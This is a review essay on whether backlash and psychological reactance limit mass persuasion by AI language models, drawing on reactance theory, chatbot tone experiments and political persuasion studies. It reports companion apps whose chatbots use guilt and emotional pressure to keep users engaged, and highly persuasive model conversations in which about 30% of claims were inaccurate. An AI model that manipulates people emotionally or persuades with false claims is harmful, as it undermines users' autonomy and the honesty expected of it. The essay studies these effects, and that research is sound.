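# Backlash and psychological reactance as limits on mass AI persuasion

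## What mass AI persuasion is and what could limit it

Mass AI persuasion is the use of AI systems, mostly large language models (LLMs), to change what large numbers of people believe or do. LLMs are trained on text and can write messages and hold conversations. Unlike a human canvasser, who talks to one voter at a time, an LLM can talk to thousands at once for a few cents each. The power this gives whoever runs the system depends partly on the audience, because people often resist attempts to change their minds. They get annoyed, argue back, distrust the source, stop reading or turn against the sender. These negative responses are called backlash. One mechanism behind backlash is psychological reactance, the motivation to restore a freedom that a person feels is under threat. Researchers and campaigners disagree about whether such resistance sets an upper limit on what AI persuaders can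 do.

### Persuasion, manipulation and scale

The usual definition of persuasion, from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, is a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication while that person stays free to choose. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on computers and persuasion, uses this definition. The freedom to choose rules out threats, and the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) also rule out payment in *Persuasion*. The requirement of intent is hard to apply when the persuader is a machine. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) drops it, and one of the paper's examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though Google did not intend to convince him. In a campaign this difficulty mostly disappears, because the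 people running the software intend to persuade.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI persuasion with a charity appeal. They had an LLM chat with people and told it to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Participants could then keep a £1 bonus or give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who heard the appeal gave about 21 pence more on average than people who had chatted about something unrelated.

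Manipulation is harder to define. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) treat it as persuasion that exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making, whereas rational persuasion relies on relevant facts and sound reasons. They acknowledge that the two can be hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame the client's body in the same session. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) also distinguish process harm, which manipulation does simply by subverting someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which follows only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. The European Union's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes, prohibiting manipulative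 techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

Anger at a persuader is poor evidence that the attempt has failed. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps, which sell friendship or romance with a chatbot. They found emotional pressure in 37% of the replies, such as guilt about leaving or a hint of something the user would miss. In controlled chats with American adults, these replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and the effect came from curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The same tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it.

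Before the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts and the company Convos used an AI assistant to text voters they had identified as undecided. The assistant offered to answer questions and favoured the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. More than 1.1 million people received the texts and over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). It is unclear how much the texts contributed to the result, because Taylor won easily and nobody reported a comparable group of voters who got no texts.

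### How experiments measure a change of mind

Experiments provide the missing comparison by including a control group. In the political studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants first rated a British policy proposal on three 0-to-100 scales, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. A computer then randomly assigned each participant to a persuasive conversation or to a control conversation, in which ChatGPT-4o talked about something non-political. Afterwards, everyone rated the proposal again. The control group shows how much ratings change without persuasion, since people may answer slightly differently the second time anyway. In an invented example, if the persuaded group's average rises from 40 to 52 and the control group's rises from 40 to 42, the effect is 12 minus 2, or 10 attitude points on the 0-to-100 scale.

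Many studies use other scales. For example, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) used a five-point scale. To compare results across scales, researchers divide an effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely people's answers spread. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have an SD of 25, a 5-point shift is an effect of 0.2 SD.

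A third unit, the percentage point, is easy to confuse with the attitude point. Chen and colleagues also report that a conversation raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points. That figure is the rise in the share of people who support the policy, not in average agreement. The two can differ widely because someone near the middle can become a supporter after a tiny shift in attitude, while a firm opponent can soften by 20 points and still not support the policy.

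Good studies are also preregistered, meaning that the researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data so that they cannot search for a favourable result later. Good studies also measure participants' attitudes. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's 2024 risk assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on raters' opinions of how persuasive a message seemed, since those opinions rarely match how much messages persuade people.

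Even a well-measured average can hide resistance. An average effect of +5 points could mean that everyone moved 5 points towards the message, or that three-quarters moved 10 points towards it and a quarter moved 10 points away. Finding those who moved away takes a separate subgroup analysis and often a much larger sample.

By these measures, current models are strong persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues found an immediate effect of 12.9 attitude points, larger than that of champion debaters and professional canvassers, but the models' effect had fallen to 1.9 points five to ten months later. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models are also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, whereas Chen and colleagues had found earlier models about as persuasive as such advertisements.

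### From one conversation to a population

An experiment pays people to have the conversation. A campaign has to find them first. Chen and colleagues borrow from the political scientist John Zaller the idea that persuasion has two steps: a voter must receive a message before she can accept it. Splitting those steps a little further gives a simple piece of accounting:

*population shift = (share reached × share who engage × average change among the engaged × share of the change that lasts) − reversal among people put off*

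"Share reached" is the fraction of the population that receives the message, and "share who engage" is the fraction of those people who read it or reply. The last term is the share of the population that the attempt moves away from the position it promotes, multiplied by the size of their lasting shift. It excludes people who took part in the conversation and moved the wrong way, because the average among the engaged already includes them. The people left are mostly those who saw the opening message, disliked it and never replied, and experiments on conversations don't include them.

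A 10-point effect in an experiment can shrink to a small fraction of a point across an electorate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a campaign texts half of a country's voters, and 4% of recipients have a proper conversation, which moves them by 10 attitude points on average. If 40% of that change survives until election day, the average shift across the whole electorate is 0.5 × 0.04 × 10 × 0.4, or 0.08 points. If the text also irritates another 2% of recipients enough to move them 3 points the other way permanently, that subtracts 0.5 × 0.02 × 3, or 0.03 points, and leaves a net gain of 0.05 points.

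In the same example, the campaign would lose ground overall if the text put off a bit more than 5% of recipients instead of 2%, even if every conversation went as well as before. So few people engage that mild annoyance among the rest can outweigh the effect of the conversations.

The invented 4% may be too high. In Wisconsin, about 1% of recipients replied. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw them, 73 (just under 1%) made at least two statements in a conversation with it. The researchers extrapolate to 130 million American adults and, assuming a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, estimate 57,000 votes, or about 0.04% of the people reached. That would make little difference nationally, but it could decide a close race if the votes were in the right place.

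By one estimate, a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. I would not rely on this comparison.

The comparison is shaky because it discounts the advertisements' effect but not the chatbot's. The advertisements are assumed to keep only 1% of their survey effect outside the survey, the lowest guess among the 12 experts consulted. At the experts' median guess of 14%, the same calculation gives a cost of about $7 per voter persuaded by video.

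Economists run the calculation in the other direction. The persuasion rate that DellaVigna and Gentzkow use starts from a change in a population and works back to the people whom the message could still win over:

*f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) ÷ [(e_T − e_C) × (1 − y_0)]*

Here *y* is the share of a group who do what the message asks, *e* is the share who received it, *T* and *C* mark the treatment and control groups, and *y_0* is the share who would have done it anyway. In their example, letters urging people to vote raise turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the treatment group got a letter and 80% of people would have voted anyway, the rate is 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%, meaning the letters persuaded half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted.

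Exposure varies more than any other term in the accounting. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) points out that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

### Three ways resistance can work

Some forms of resistance weaken a message's effect. Readers change their views less when they think up objections while reading, which psychologists call counterarguing, or when they discount a claim because of its source. At most, this kind of resistance reduces the effect to zero. The sender has then wasted a message, but can send another if messages cost little.

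Opinion reversal, also known as backfire or boomerang, is attitude change away from the position a message argues for. When this happens, sending more messages reduces support further. In a study summarised by the Harvard School of Public Health, researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. Participants with an unfavourable view of scientific authority found the messages increasingly tiring and became less likely to support measures against climate change. Those with a favourable view became more likely to support them. Whether such a campaign gains or loses support overall depends on the mix of its audience, and a sender who can tell the two groups apart can avoid messaging the sceptics.

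Other people never read the message because they ignore the text, block the number, or use a platform whose identity checks keep the bot out. Reach or engagement is then zero, and a more skilled persuader cannot make up for that. Much of this is not backlash, since someone who does not care about politics can ignore a political chatbot without feeling any need to resist it. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect most people to keep consuming little political news however widely AI spreads.

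### Two opposed expectations

One expectation is that people will learn to recognise machine persuasion and then discount or avoid it. Political texting offers a precedent. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, says that campaign texts worked until campaigns overused them. A voter in Cleveland who gets up to five a day told Javaid that they make her "super, super annoyed", and that she would not know who was behind an AI's messages either. If campaigns overuse AI conversations in the same way, those may become less effective too.

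The contrary expectation is that a good machine persuader will not provoke resistance, because people have little reason to push back if they don't notice pressure or falsehoods. An AI system does not lose patience or run out of time. Tom Carroll, the head of Convos, calls his product "the greatest volunteer you've ever had", one that answers within 30 seconds in any language. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that an AI system can adjust its approach to each reply and gradually move someone over a long exchange, in steps too small to notice. There is some evidence for the pleasant manner, at least. Participants in the Save the Children experiment rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers. In the same series of studies, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether participants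 felt that the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

Both expectations could hold at once, because they concern different groups of recipients. Marty Santalucia, whose firm Vector Political runs campaign bots, told Javaid that 5 to 10% of people respond to the texts and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more. That means between 0.5% and 2% of recipients have a long conversation. A patient, agreeable bot may be very persuasive to these people while everyone else becomes quicker to delete the opening message.

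The prediction that people will learn also concerns many contacts over months, but most experiments cover only one contact. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week. They also concluded that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of participants to detect how the effects of repeated exposure to partisan media build up.

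## How psychological reactance works

In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance. Reactance is the motive to win back a threatened freedom. The theory covers irritation at pressure, but not irritation at a chatbot for being slow or misunderstanding a question. How relevant it is to AI persuasion therefore depends on how much pressure people feel when a machine argues with them.

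### From threat to restoration

Brehm defines a freedom as something a person knows about and feels able to do, so someone who never believed she had a choice can't feel that a message threatens it. Freedoms include attitudes and emotions as well as actions, according to *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019), so thinking what one likes about immigration is a freedom just as buying cigarettes is.

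Persuasion threatens a freedom without removing it, as a ban would. Reynolds-Tylus acknowledges that every persuasive message threatens freedom to some extent, since recommending one option means discouraging the others. Even a favour can arouse reactance if it comes with pressure to return it, as Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Tread on Me*, a handbook chapter on reactance theory.

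People can restore a threatened freedom directly, by doing what the message forbids or refusing what it recommends. One example in the chapter is a 1989 study in which underage American college students drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. People can also restore the freedom indirectly. A student who resents an anti-drinking message may find drinking more appealing, spend time with heavy drinkers, deny that heavy drinking is a problem, smoke marijuana instead, or decide that the people behind the message are foolish.

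Only some of these responses reverse a person's opinion, so strong reactance can leave opinion on the topic unchanged. The student who now likes drinking more has moved away from the message, but the one who thinks its senders are fools may view drinking just as she did before.

In 1991, Bensley and Wu ran the experiment that set the pattern for research on messages. They gave college students forcefully or mildly worded anti-drinking messages and compared how much the students drank. The forceful messages increased drinking more than the mild ones did. Most later experiments follow the same plan, with words such as "must" and "ought" in one version and "perhaps" and "maybe" in the other.

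A weakness of this plan is that it compares two messages only with each other. A forceful message that persuades less than a mild one may still persuade more than no message at all.

Brehm expected people to feel more reactance when the threatened freedom matters more to them, when the threat is more severe, when it affects a larger share of their freedoms, and when it implies that further threats will follow. The evidence for these predictions is uneven. Several experiments support the prediction about severity, but the prediction about the share of freedoms rests mainly on a single 1970 study, and a 1975 study failed to support it. The audience's state of mind also matters. Rosenberg and Siegel found in 2021 that a controlling message aroused the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain beforehand. Among people who felt uncertain, controlling and supportive messages aroused about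 the same amount.

Further threats matter for any campaign that contacts people repeatedly, but the theory doesn't predict whether repetition will increase resistance or reduce it. Siegel and Rosenberg proposed in 2025 that two threats close together can start a "reactive spiral", in which anger left over from one message makes people hypersensitive to the next. But Schumpe, Bélanger and Nisa reported in 2020 that people who had vented their reactance on a decoy message resisted the following message less. People who try to restore a freedom and fail may also stop trying. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, cite research in which reactance was stronger just before a restriction took effect than afterwards.

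Some people are also more prone to reactance than others. Researchers try to measure this trait with questionnaires, asking people whether they agree with statements such as "When someone forces me to do something, I feel like doing the opposite." In a 2024 experiment by Soveri and colleagues, a message that called COVID-19 vaccination mandatory aroused more reactance than one that called it voluntary, but only among people who scored high on the trait. The questionnaires have critics, including Brehm himself, who suggested with Miron in 2006 that they might measure only emotion.

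### Anger and negative thoughts

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly. Researchers inferred it from its supposed effects, such as people liking an option more when it was forbidden, so it became too easy to blame reactance whenever a message failed.

In 2005 the communication researchers Dillard and Shen set out to measure reactance. They compared four accounts of what it consists of. In the first, reactance is purely thought, in the form of counterarguing. In the second, it is purely emotion, namely anger. In the third, it includes both, and anger and counterarguing each affect attitude separately. In the fourth, the two are so intertwined that their effects can't be separated, because both are signs of one underlying state.

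Dillard and Shen ran one experiment on flossing and another on student drinking, each with a high-threat and a low-threat message. They tested which of the four models best described the path from threat to attitude. The intertwined model fitted best in both experiments, and anger and negative thoughts contributed about equally. In 2007, Rains and Turner added another model, in which anger leads to counterarguments, but the intertwined model fitted better than that one too.

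Dillard and Shen measured anger by asking people how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them feel, each on a scale from 0 to 4. Measuring negative thoughts takes more work. Participants write down whatever went through their minds while reading. Coders then split the text into single thoughts, remove statements of emotion and anything irrelevant to the message, and count the negative thoughts that remain. Many later studies instead ask people how negative their thoughts were. This is quicker, but Reynolds-Tylus notes that nobody had systematically checked whether it works as well.

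Anger and negative thoughts can also come from bad grammar or an ugly font. For this reason researchers measure perceived threat separately, with statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me", and place it earlier in the chain:

*forceful wording → perceived threat → anger and negative thoughts → less favourable attitude or intention*

Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, tested the order of the middle two steps in an experiment with 955 people and found strong evidence that putting threat before reactance fits better than the alternatives. The people under pressure were advisers, and those who felt more reactance to a request for help gave worse advice.

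The measure of reactance is not specific to threats to freedom. *The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang* reports that poor arguments and personal insults produce the same intertwined pattern of anger and negative thoughts. A high score therefore shows that a message annoyed someone, but not that the person felt pressured. In the same experiment, freedom threats and poor arguments made people resist the message, but only the insult moved them away from its position.

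Some of the best-known comparisons in reactance research mix insult with pressure. One compared two anti-drug advertisements, "It's your health, your body, your brain" and "Only complete idiots would do drugs". Adolescents who saw the first reported lower intentions to use cannabis than those who saw the second. Researchers classed the second as controlling language, but it contains no command and may have been less effective because it called people idiots.

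### How much forceful wording costs

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2025) gives the most precise pooled estimates, combining 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Forceful wording correlated with anger at *r* = .21, with negative thoughts at .17 and with reactance overall at .20. When half the participants read the forceful version and half read a milder one, a correlation of .20 means the two groups differ by about 0.4 SD, a moderate effect. Reactance was almost the same whether a message stressed the gains from following its advice or the losses from ignoring it (*r* = −.02).

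The link from reactance to persuasion was of similar size, at −.23 for anger and −.18 for negative thoughts. Multiplying the links gives a rough estimate of how much bossiness reduces persuasion overall. The effect through anger is .21 × −.23, or about −.05, which is a difference of about 0.1 SD. On a 100-point scale with an SD of 25, that is 2 or 3 attitude points. The effect through negative thoughts is about −.03. Because the two routes overlap, their effects can't simply be added.

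Even this small figure may be too high. People who already dislike the advice are probably both angrier at the message and harder to persuade, so the wording may not explain all of the correlation between anger and failure to persuade. But single experiments sometimes find larger effects. In *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025), 190 Americans who were not yet fully vaccinated against COVID-19 read a post that looked as if it came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It told them either "Please choose to get" a vaccine or "You MUST get" one. The forceful version raised perceived threat from 3.09 to 3.97 on a seven-point scale, or about 0.6 SD. It also lowered attitudes to vaccination, through threat and then reactance, by an estimated 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, which is equivalent to 4 attitude points.

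Neither calculation implies that bossy messages turn people against what they recommend. The pooled figures show that angrier readers were less persuaded, which could be true even if everyone moved a little towards the message. They therefore don't support the claim in *Ditch the directives*, Hong Kong Baptist University's press release for Li and Shi's work, that forceful language drives audiences "to do the exact opposite".

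*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), another recent synthesis, covers 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and broadly confirms the chain. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that perceived threat was strongly associated with reactance, but reactance was only fairly weakly associated with persuasion. The number of threatening features in a message, such as commands, absolute claims and exclamation marks, did not predict how strongly people reacted, and a message with three such features was not reliably worse than one with a single "must".

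The results also varied widely between studies. Ma and colleagues found that age, gender and type of sample accounted for some of the variation, and Petrova mentions a hint that reactance may harm persuasion more among men than among women. The pooled correlation of .20 is therefore a poor guide to any particular campaign, which could provoke hardly anyone or cause a great deal of anger.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns health. Ma and colleagues excluded even organ donation, because it benefits other people. Telling someone to stop smoking threatens a daily habit, and Li and Shi found more reactance when messages targeted repeated behaviours. An argument about trade policy threatens nothing so concrete, so it might provoke less reactance, but it might provoke more if the person's political views are important to her.

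Most of the messages studied were written, which is less of a problem for judging chatbots because they mostly write too. Relying on text may even put them at a disadvantage, since Li and Shi found more reactance to text alone than to video. The university suggests that firm language seems harsher without a voice or face to soften it.

### What makes people less reactant

The simplest way to reduce reactance is to avoid commands. Messages with words like "perhaps" and "consider" arouse less reactance than messages with "must", though they can also be less clear about what the audience is being asked to do. Another way is to keep the clear instruction and end with a reminder such as "The choice is yours." Miller and colleagues found in 2007 that this made a message about exercise less threatening. Bessarabova and colleagues found in 2017 that such a reminder helped a forceful message about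 recycling but not a mild one. In radio advertisements for organ donation, it did not help at all. The reminder seems to work by reducing reactance that the rest of the message has caused, and a polite message causes little.

Offering a real choice also reduces reactance. In a 1975 experiment, Heilman and Garner asked people to comply, using either a promise of reward or a threat of punishment, and gave them either one way to comply or four. Promises worked better than threats when there was only one way, but the gap shrank when there were four. Shen (2015), in *Antecedents to psychological reactance*, found something similar with 814 people and messages about skin cancer. A choice between behaviours lowered reactance most when the wording was threatening. All the choices served the sender's purpose, so a persuader can reduce reactance this way without giving up anything.

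Schumpe and Leander recommend looking for the goal behind an unwanted behaviour and offering another way to reach it. In one of their examples, thrill-seekers became less willing to support political violence after researchers showed them a peaceful but exciting way to advance the same cause.

Health messages can also feel less threatening when they are set both at a distant time and among people remote from the reader, as Hu, Boman and Warner (2021) found in a test with 245 people.

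Stories are a popular way to reduce reactance because they make the persuasive purpose less obvious. In a 2010 study, Moyer-Gusé and Nabi showed students either a television drama or a news-style programme about teenage pregnancy. Students who watched the drama perceived less intent to persuade, and those who perceived less intent showed less reactance.

A story doesn't remove reactance, though. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, Hachaturyan, Adam and colleagues (2021) showed 4,013 British adults an animated film about earthquakes, about sunscreen, or about a mother and daughter, with a message about eating less sugar. On a five-point scale, perceived threat averaged 1.46 for the earthquake film, 1.83 for the sunscreen film and between 2.20 and 2.34 for the sugar film, depending on the narrator. Reactance also rose, from 1.56 to about 2. A child narrator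 aroused as much reactance as a doctor, although the researchers had hoped the child would seem harmless, and viewers thought the doctor was better qualified.

These scores are still low. A 2 means "disagree", so the typical viewer of the sugar film denied being angry or pressured. Agreement with the film's message averaged about 4.2 out of 5, which shows that a message viewers agree with can still arouse measurable reactance. The agreement score doesn't measure how far the film changed anyone's mind, because each group rated the message of its own film.

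Humour is riskier. *Two Sides of the Same Quip* tested the vaccination post with and without a joke that anyone who had survived the arcade ball pit as a child need not worry about what was in the vaccine. The funnier people found the post, the less reactance they felt, but the joke also increased reactance directly, by nearly twice as much as its funniness reduced it. The joke also didn't reduce the effect of "You MUST". The paper suggests that joking about a pandemic may have made the agency seem flippant and disrespectful to people with doubts.

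The evidence from long conversations comes mostly from psychotherapy. *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level* pools 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients and finds that less directive treatment works much better for highly reactant patients (an effect of 0.79 SD). This is indirect evidence about persuasion, since patients usually want to change. Still, the effect is large enough to suggest that a persuader who notices resistance and becomes less directive could avoid much of it, and an LLM can do that in each conversation.

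### A chatbot in three tones

*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) tested the effect of an LLM's tone. The study asked 158 Americans to each imagine two situations, one that mainly affected themselves and one that affected society. In one example, the participant has high blood pressure and has decided to eat better, but now intends to order fries and a Coke. Participants told a chatbot what they intended to do, and GPT-4o wrote a reply of one or two sentences against it.

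The reply came in one of three styles. The direct bot told people what they should not do and what they should do instead. The polite bot made suggestions and respected the person's choice. The "verbal leakage" bot imitated a slip of the tongue by letting out a blunt opinion, hesitating, and correcting itself with something milder. Participants rated the replies on seven-point scales and described in their own words how the reply had affected their plan.

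| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Would change plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |
| Plan unaffected | 52% | 27% | 40% |

The polite bot aroused the least anger and persuaded three times as many people as the direct one, judging by participants' written responses. Some people who got the direct bot explicitly described opinion reversal. One wrote, "Made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm", but admitted that its advice was correct. Another did not want "a technological parent".

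Verbal leakage felt at least as threatening as direct orders and made people about as angry, yet participants rated it as more persuasive. Some liked it because it resembled a sarcastic friend. Other qualities of a message can evidently offset some of the effect of threat and anger on how persuasive it seems.

Politeness also had a drawback. Participants called the polite bot bland and generic, and one expected to "probably just forget about it". A polite campaign message may likewise fail to interest people, so politeness could lower the share who engage while increasing the effect on those who do.

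The threefold difference calls for caution because the situations were imaginary, the chat lasted a few lines, and participants predicted their own behaviour. The scenarios also said the person had already decided to eat better or travel sustainably, so the bot was defending a goal the person supposedly held. A campaign bot usually argues for a goal the voter has not adopted.

The larger problem is that the polite bot often gave reasons, while the direct bot was designed to give only instructions. One of the polite bot's replies mentioned a smaller carbon footprint, and another said that vegetables would be healthier. The direct bot may have failed partly because it offered no argument, and several participants complained that its replies were too brief.

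In the earlier studies of machines that Cox and colleagues review, politeness doesn't always work better. In one experiment, people exercised harder with an impolite robot than with a polite one. The effect of human-like qualities also varies. In a study of dietary advice, commands aroused more reactance when given as text than when given by a robot that used gestures and expressions, but in a study about saving energy and resources, the more human-like machine aroused more reactance.

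### Pressure and argument

Experimenters provoke reactance with phrases such as "you must", "it is impossible to deny" and "stop the denial". These phrases tell the reader what to do or believe without giving a reason, and they leave no room to disagree. If an AI instead tells a donor how many children a donation would feed, answers objections and leaves the decision to the donor, Brehm's theory predicts little reactance, because the donor remains free to find the argument unconvincing.

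An argument can still pressure people if the speaker treats disagreement as impossible. A voter is free to weigh evidence about tuition costs against other things, but a speaker who says "no reasonable person could oppose this" denies that freedom, however many statistics come first. Weak arguments produce the same anger and negative thoughts as commands, so a persuader with better evidence should irritate people less. This fits the good impression that the fact-giving AI made in the Save the Children experiment.

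People may resist even a polite message. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* distinguishes threats to freedom from two other motives, reluctance to change and concern about deception. Someone who has voted for the same party for thirty years may not want to change however gently a bot argues, and someone who suspects a trick may trust a gentle bot less than a blunt one. Perceived intent to persuade can also arouse reactance without forceful wording, so politeness may not help much once people know the bot is meant to persuade them.

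A single polite message may not threaten someone's sense of freedom, but the tenth in a week might feel like pressure, even if each one ends with "The choice is yours."

If reactance makes people move away from a courteous AI's position, those who do so should be the ones who felt it was trying to decide for them, and they should be just as resistant when its evidence is good. If weak arguments are the cause, better evidence should persuade some of the people who moved away.

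## How far AI systems move opinions, and whether they push anyone away

Long before chatbots could argue, psychologists and political scientists were looking for people whose views move away from a message's position. For some years they thought such people were common, at least among partisans, but larger experiments mostly failed to find them. Experiments with AI have mostly failed to find them too, although the usual analysis could miss a sizeable minority.

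### The rise and decline of the backfire effect

The idea owes most to Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler's 2010 paper *When Corrections Fail*. They gave students a mock news story in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq by mentioning weapons of mass destruction. Some students also read that American inspectors had found no such weapons. Conservatives who read this correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons than conservatives who didn't. In a second experiment, the share of conservatives who believed that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue was 36% without a correction and 67% with one.

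Each experiment had fewer than 200 students, and when Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq test a few months later, conservatives as a whole did not backfire. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter gave more than 10,000 people corrections on 52 topics, choosing the kind of partisan issue where backfire seemed most likely. None of the corrections backfired. Nyhan and Reifler later joined them in a study of false claims by Donald Trump. Corrections made even Trump's supporters more accurate but didn't reduce their support for him.

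Campaigns try to change support for policies, so tests on policy attitudes are more relevant to them than tests on facts. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three such tests for *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They checked whether opponents of a policy who read evidence in its favour ended up more opposed than opponents who read none. They found no such backlash in any of the three experiments.

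In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock drew on many more experiments and found that supporters and opponents usually move in the same direction by similar amounts. Anyone who looks only at the gap between the two groups can easily mistake this pattern for stubbornness. For example, if an argument moves one group from 30 to 35 on a 100-point scale and the other from 70 to 75, both groups have changed their views but they are still 40 points apart.

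Messages still occasionally push people the other way. In a 2014 experiment with 1,759 American parents, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues found that debunking the claimed link between the measles vaccine and autism reduced belief in it, but also reduced the intention to vaccinate among the parents with the least favourable view of vaccines. In an experiment reported in 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to follow a bot that reposted 24 messages a day from the opposing side's politicians and commentators. After a month, Republicans had become substantially more conservative, while Democrats had barely changed.

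These cases have little in common. The parents accepted the information and still became less inclined towards the behaviour it was meant to encourage. The Republicans got a month of partisan posts, most presumably written for people who already agreed. A chatbot that answers one person's objections isn't much like either case, so we can't be sure from the older research how people react to it.

### Hundreds of issues, mostly one direction

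*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 LLMs, for nine minutes on average. The experiments involved 42,357 different people, some of whom took part more than once, which brings the total participant count to 76,977.

The average effect was 9.4 attitude points. Among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position it was 15.2 points, the opposite of what we would expect if persuasion generally backfired. Opponents have more room to move, because someone who starts at 20 can rise by 80 points and someone who starts at 80 by only 20. Extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat a survey, but the comparison with the control group removes most of this drift.

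Making the AI more persuasive didn't push opponents away either. Hackenburg and colleagues picked the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, based on the LLM, its instructions and its training. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and moved those who initially opposed the AI's position by 26.1. The AI made 22.5 factual claims per conversation in this group, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims per conversation overall.

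Some models had instructions to draw out the person's own views before arguing, a method called deep canvassing, while others had to present the policy in terms of the person's moral values. Campaigners use both methods partly to get around resistance, yet both worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the instruction to be persuasive. If resistance had been the main obstacle, deep canvassing and moral framing should have done better. However, LLMs may be bad at these methods, or people may find a machine's interest in their feelings unconvincing.

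### Candidates, advertisements and champion debaters

Opinions about famous politicians should be harder to change than opinions about obscure policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this before the 2024 American presidential election. More than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the results, reports a shift of 2 to 3 points toward the chatbot's candidate on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. The shift was larger among the candidate's opponents than among supporters. In a Massachusetts experiment about legalising psychedelic drugs, where most people presumably had weaker views, the shift exceeded 10 points.

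Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were that day. Americans who talked to the pro-Harris bot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who talked to the pro-Trump bot. The corresponding gap for Trump was 2.2 points. The gaps were larger in Canada (8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre) and Poland (9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki). Each gap compares bots that argued for opposing candidates, so it overstates the effect of either bot alone. Among people who talked to the pro-Harris bot, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 points from before the conversation to after it.

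Backlash could also affect turnout, if an irritating bot made the other candidate's supporters more determined to vote. Lin and colleagues found no sign of this in the United States. The pro-Harris bot left Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting almost unchanged (+0.2 points), and the pro-Trump bot did the same for Harris supporters (+0.4).

The one drop was among Carney supporters who were already 100% certain to vote. Their average likelihood of voting fell by 1.2 points after they talked to the pro-Carney bot. This is weak evidence of reversal. People at 100% can only stay there or go down, so any random change lowers the average. The result was also no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

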